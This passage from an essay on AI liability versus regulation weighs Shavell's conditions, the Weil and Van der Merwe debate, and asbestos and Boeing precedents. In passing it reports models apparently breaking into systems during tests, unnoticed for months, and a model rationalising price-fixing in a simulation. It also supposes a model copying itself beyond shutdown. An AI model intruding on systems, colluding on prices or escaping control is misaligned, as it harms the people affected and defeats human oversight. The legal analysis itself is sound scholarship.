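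Even in aviation, correction sometimes comes too late. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and families began suing within weeks. The FAA estimated that the flaw, if left alone, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, brought the death toll to 346, and regulators then grounded the planes worldwide. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that large disasters, including the Challenger explosion, commonly follow this pattern, in which people know about the hazard beforehand but organizational and economic pressures keep them from acting.

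Correction can be delayed when harm is slow to appear, as it was with asbestos in the United States. In 1930, a British government report found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers examined, and Britain regulated factory dust the next year. American industry kept expanding its use of asbestos for another four decades. The diseases often took 20 years or more to appear, and workers' compensation laws kept most victims from suing their employers.

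The turning point in the courts came in 1973, 43 years after the British report, when a federal appeals court held in *Borel v. Fibreboard* that asbestos manufacturers were liable for failing to warn an insulation worker. In 1977, lawyers obtained letters from the 1930s in which industry executives discussed keeping the danger quiet. By the time Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, many of the people its products would kill had already breathed in the dust.

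The AI test incidents were sudden, like plane crashes, but easy to miss, like asbestos harm. A plane crash is obvious, whereas Anthropic's January intrusion went unrecognized for about seven months. For AI to achieve the kind of correction aviation did, someone would have to look for such incidents routinely and tell competitors what they find.

### Gap-filler or centerpiece

Scholars who agree that AI developers should face liability disagree about how much to expect from it. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider tort law a useful gap-filler. They would choose regulation if they could have only one, but would keep liability as a supplement after regulation arrives, because it can punish violations that regulators miss and encourage companies to do more than the rules require. Weil replies that liability should be the centerpiece because it addresses what Weil considers the basic problem,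 which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them.

Shavell, the economist who analyzed judgment-proof companies, also set out four conditions for choosing between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. Regulation works better when companies cannot pay for the harm they might cause, or when they are likely to escape a lawsuit. Administrative cost usually favors liability, because courts act only after an injury, while regulators must supervise everyone. The table shows how frontier AI scores on these conditions under each side's arguments.

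| Shavell's condition | Van der Merwe and colleagues | Weil |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more | Favors liability, but developers may misjudge their own models | Strongly favors liability |
| Ability to pay | Favors regulation for very large harms | Favors liability, if the law adds punitive damages and compulsory insurance |
| Chance of escaping suit | Favors regulation, because victims may not know that AI was involved | Mostly favors liability, because AI harms are fairly easy to trace |
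| Administrative cost | Mixed, because negligence cases need technical experts | Favors strict liability, because courts need not decide what reasonable care required |

The 2026 incidents weakly support liability on the question of who has the relevant knowledge. Only Anthropic could have searched its own records, a search that eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. But its testing before release had not shown that its models would behave this badly. It had never tried a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted limits. A regulator writing detailed rules in 2025 would probably not have thought of such a test either. This supports Weil's argument that regulators are good at enforcing established precautions and poor at making companies search for new ones.

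Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about which developers will act on their own knowledge. Suppose a model has a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster, and releasing it makes financial sense only if the chance is below 2 percent. If five companies with similar models estimate the risk at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent, only the most overconfident company releases its model, even though the average estimate is correct. Economists call this the winner's curse. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, which would add a more cautious decision-maker.

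Requiring insurance would also make developers better able to pay damages, though only up to what insurers or the company's investors can cover. Weil admits that this is partly regulation, since a developer without coverage could not deploy. The two sides therefore disagree more about who should judge the risk than about whether someone should be able to stop a release. Van der Merwe and colleagues would give that job to officials who enforce safety standards or issue licenses, while Weil would give it to insurers.

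Van der Merwe and colleagues have a stronger case than Weil on whether developers can escape being sued. Weil compares AI with climate change, and AI harms are certainly easier to trace, since nobody can link a particular flood to a particular power plant. But the victims in Anthropic's incidents did not know that anyone had broken in, let alone that a model had done it. Requiring developers to tell victims about intrusions would help victims sue, without detailed rules about how to build or test models.

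Administrative cost should matter least, because there are so few frontier developers that supervising them would cost little compared with the harm at stake. Shavell thought a complete solution should use both liability and regulation, in a balance that depends on the four conditions. The balance favors liability for injuries that a developer can pay for and victims can trace. For catastrophes, the second and third conditions favor regulation unless legislatures adopt most of Weil's changes.

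### Harms with no plaintiff

Some harms are too small for any one victim to sue over. Anthropic reports that one of its models found reasons to fix prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier called price-fixing unethical. If AI agents fixed prices in real shops and overcharged 50 million people by $2 each, the total would be $100 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $2. A class action could combine the claims, unless the customers had waived the right to join one. A state attorney general could also sue if the state discovered the overcharging.

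Other harms do not fit tort law however large they are. Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that spreading misinformation or interfering with an election is unlikely to give anyone a claim. Governments often have immunity, so liability would do little to control a developer that had become part of one.

Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and courts might have no useful remedy to offer after a permanent loss of control over an AI system. If a model copied itself to computers around the world and nobody could shut it down, its developer could pay out everything it owned and obey every court order without regaining control. People born later would also live with the result, but they cannot sue today.

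People alive now generally cannot sue over the risk either. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a railroad worker had breathed asbestos dust on the job for about three years and feared cancer but was not ill. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover for emotional distress unless he developed symptoms. Likewise, a developer that exposes everyone to a 1 percent chance of extinction owes them nothing under ordinary tort law. Weil concedes that near-miss damages would not help if the developer is confident that no smaller accident will come first.
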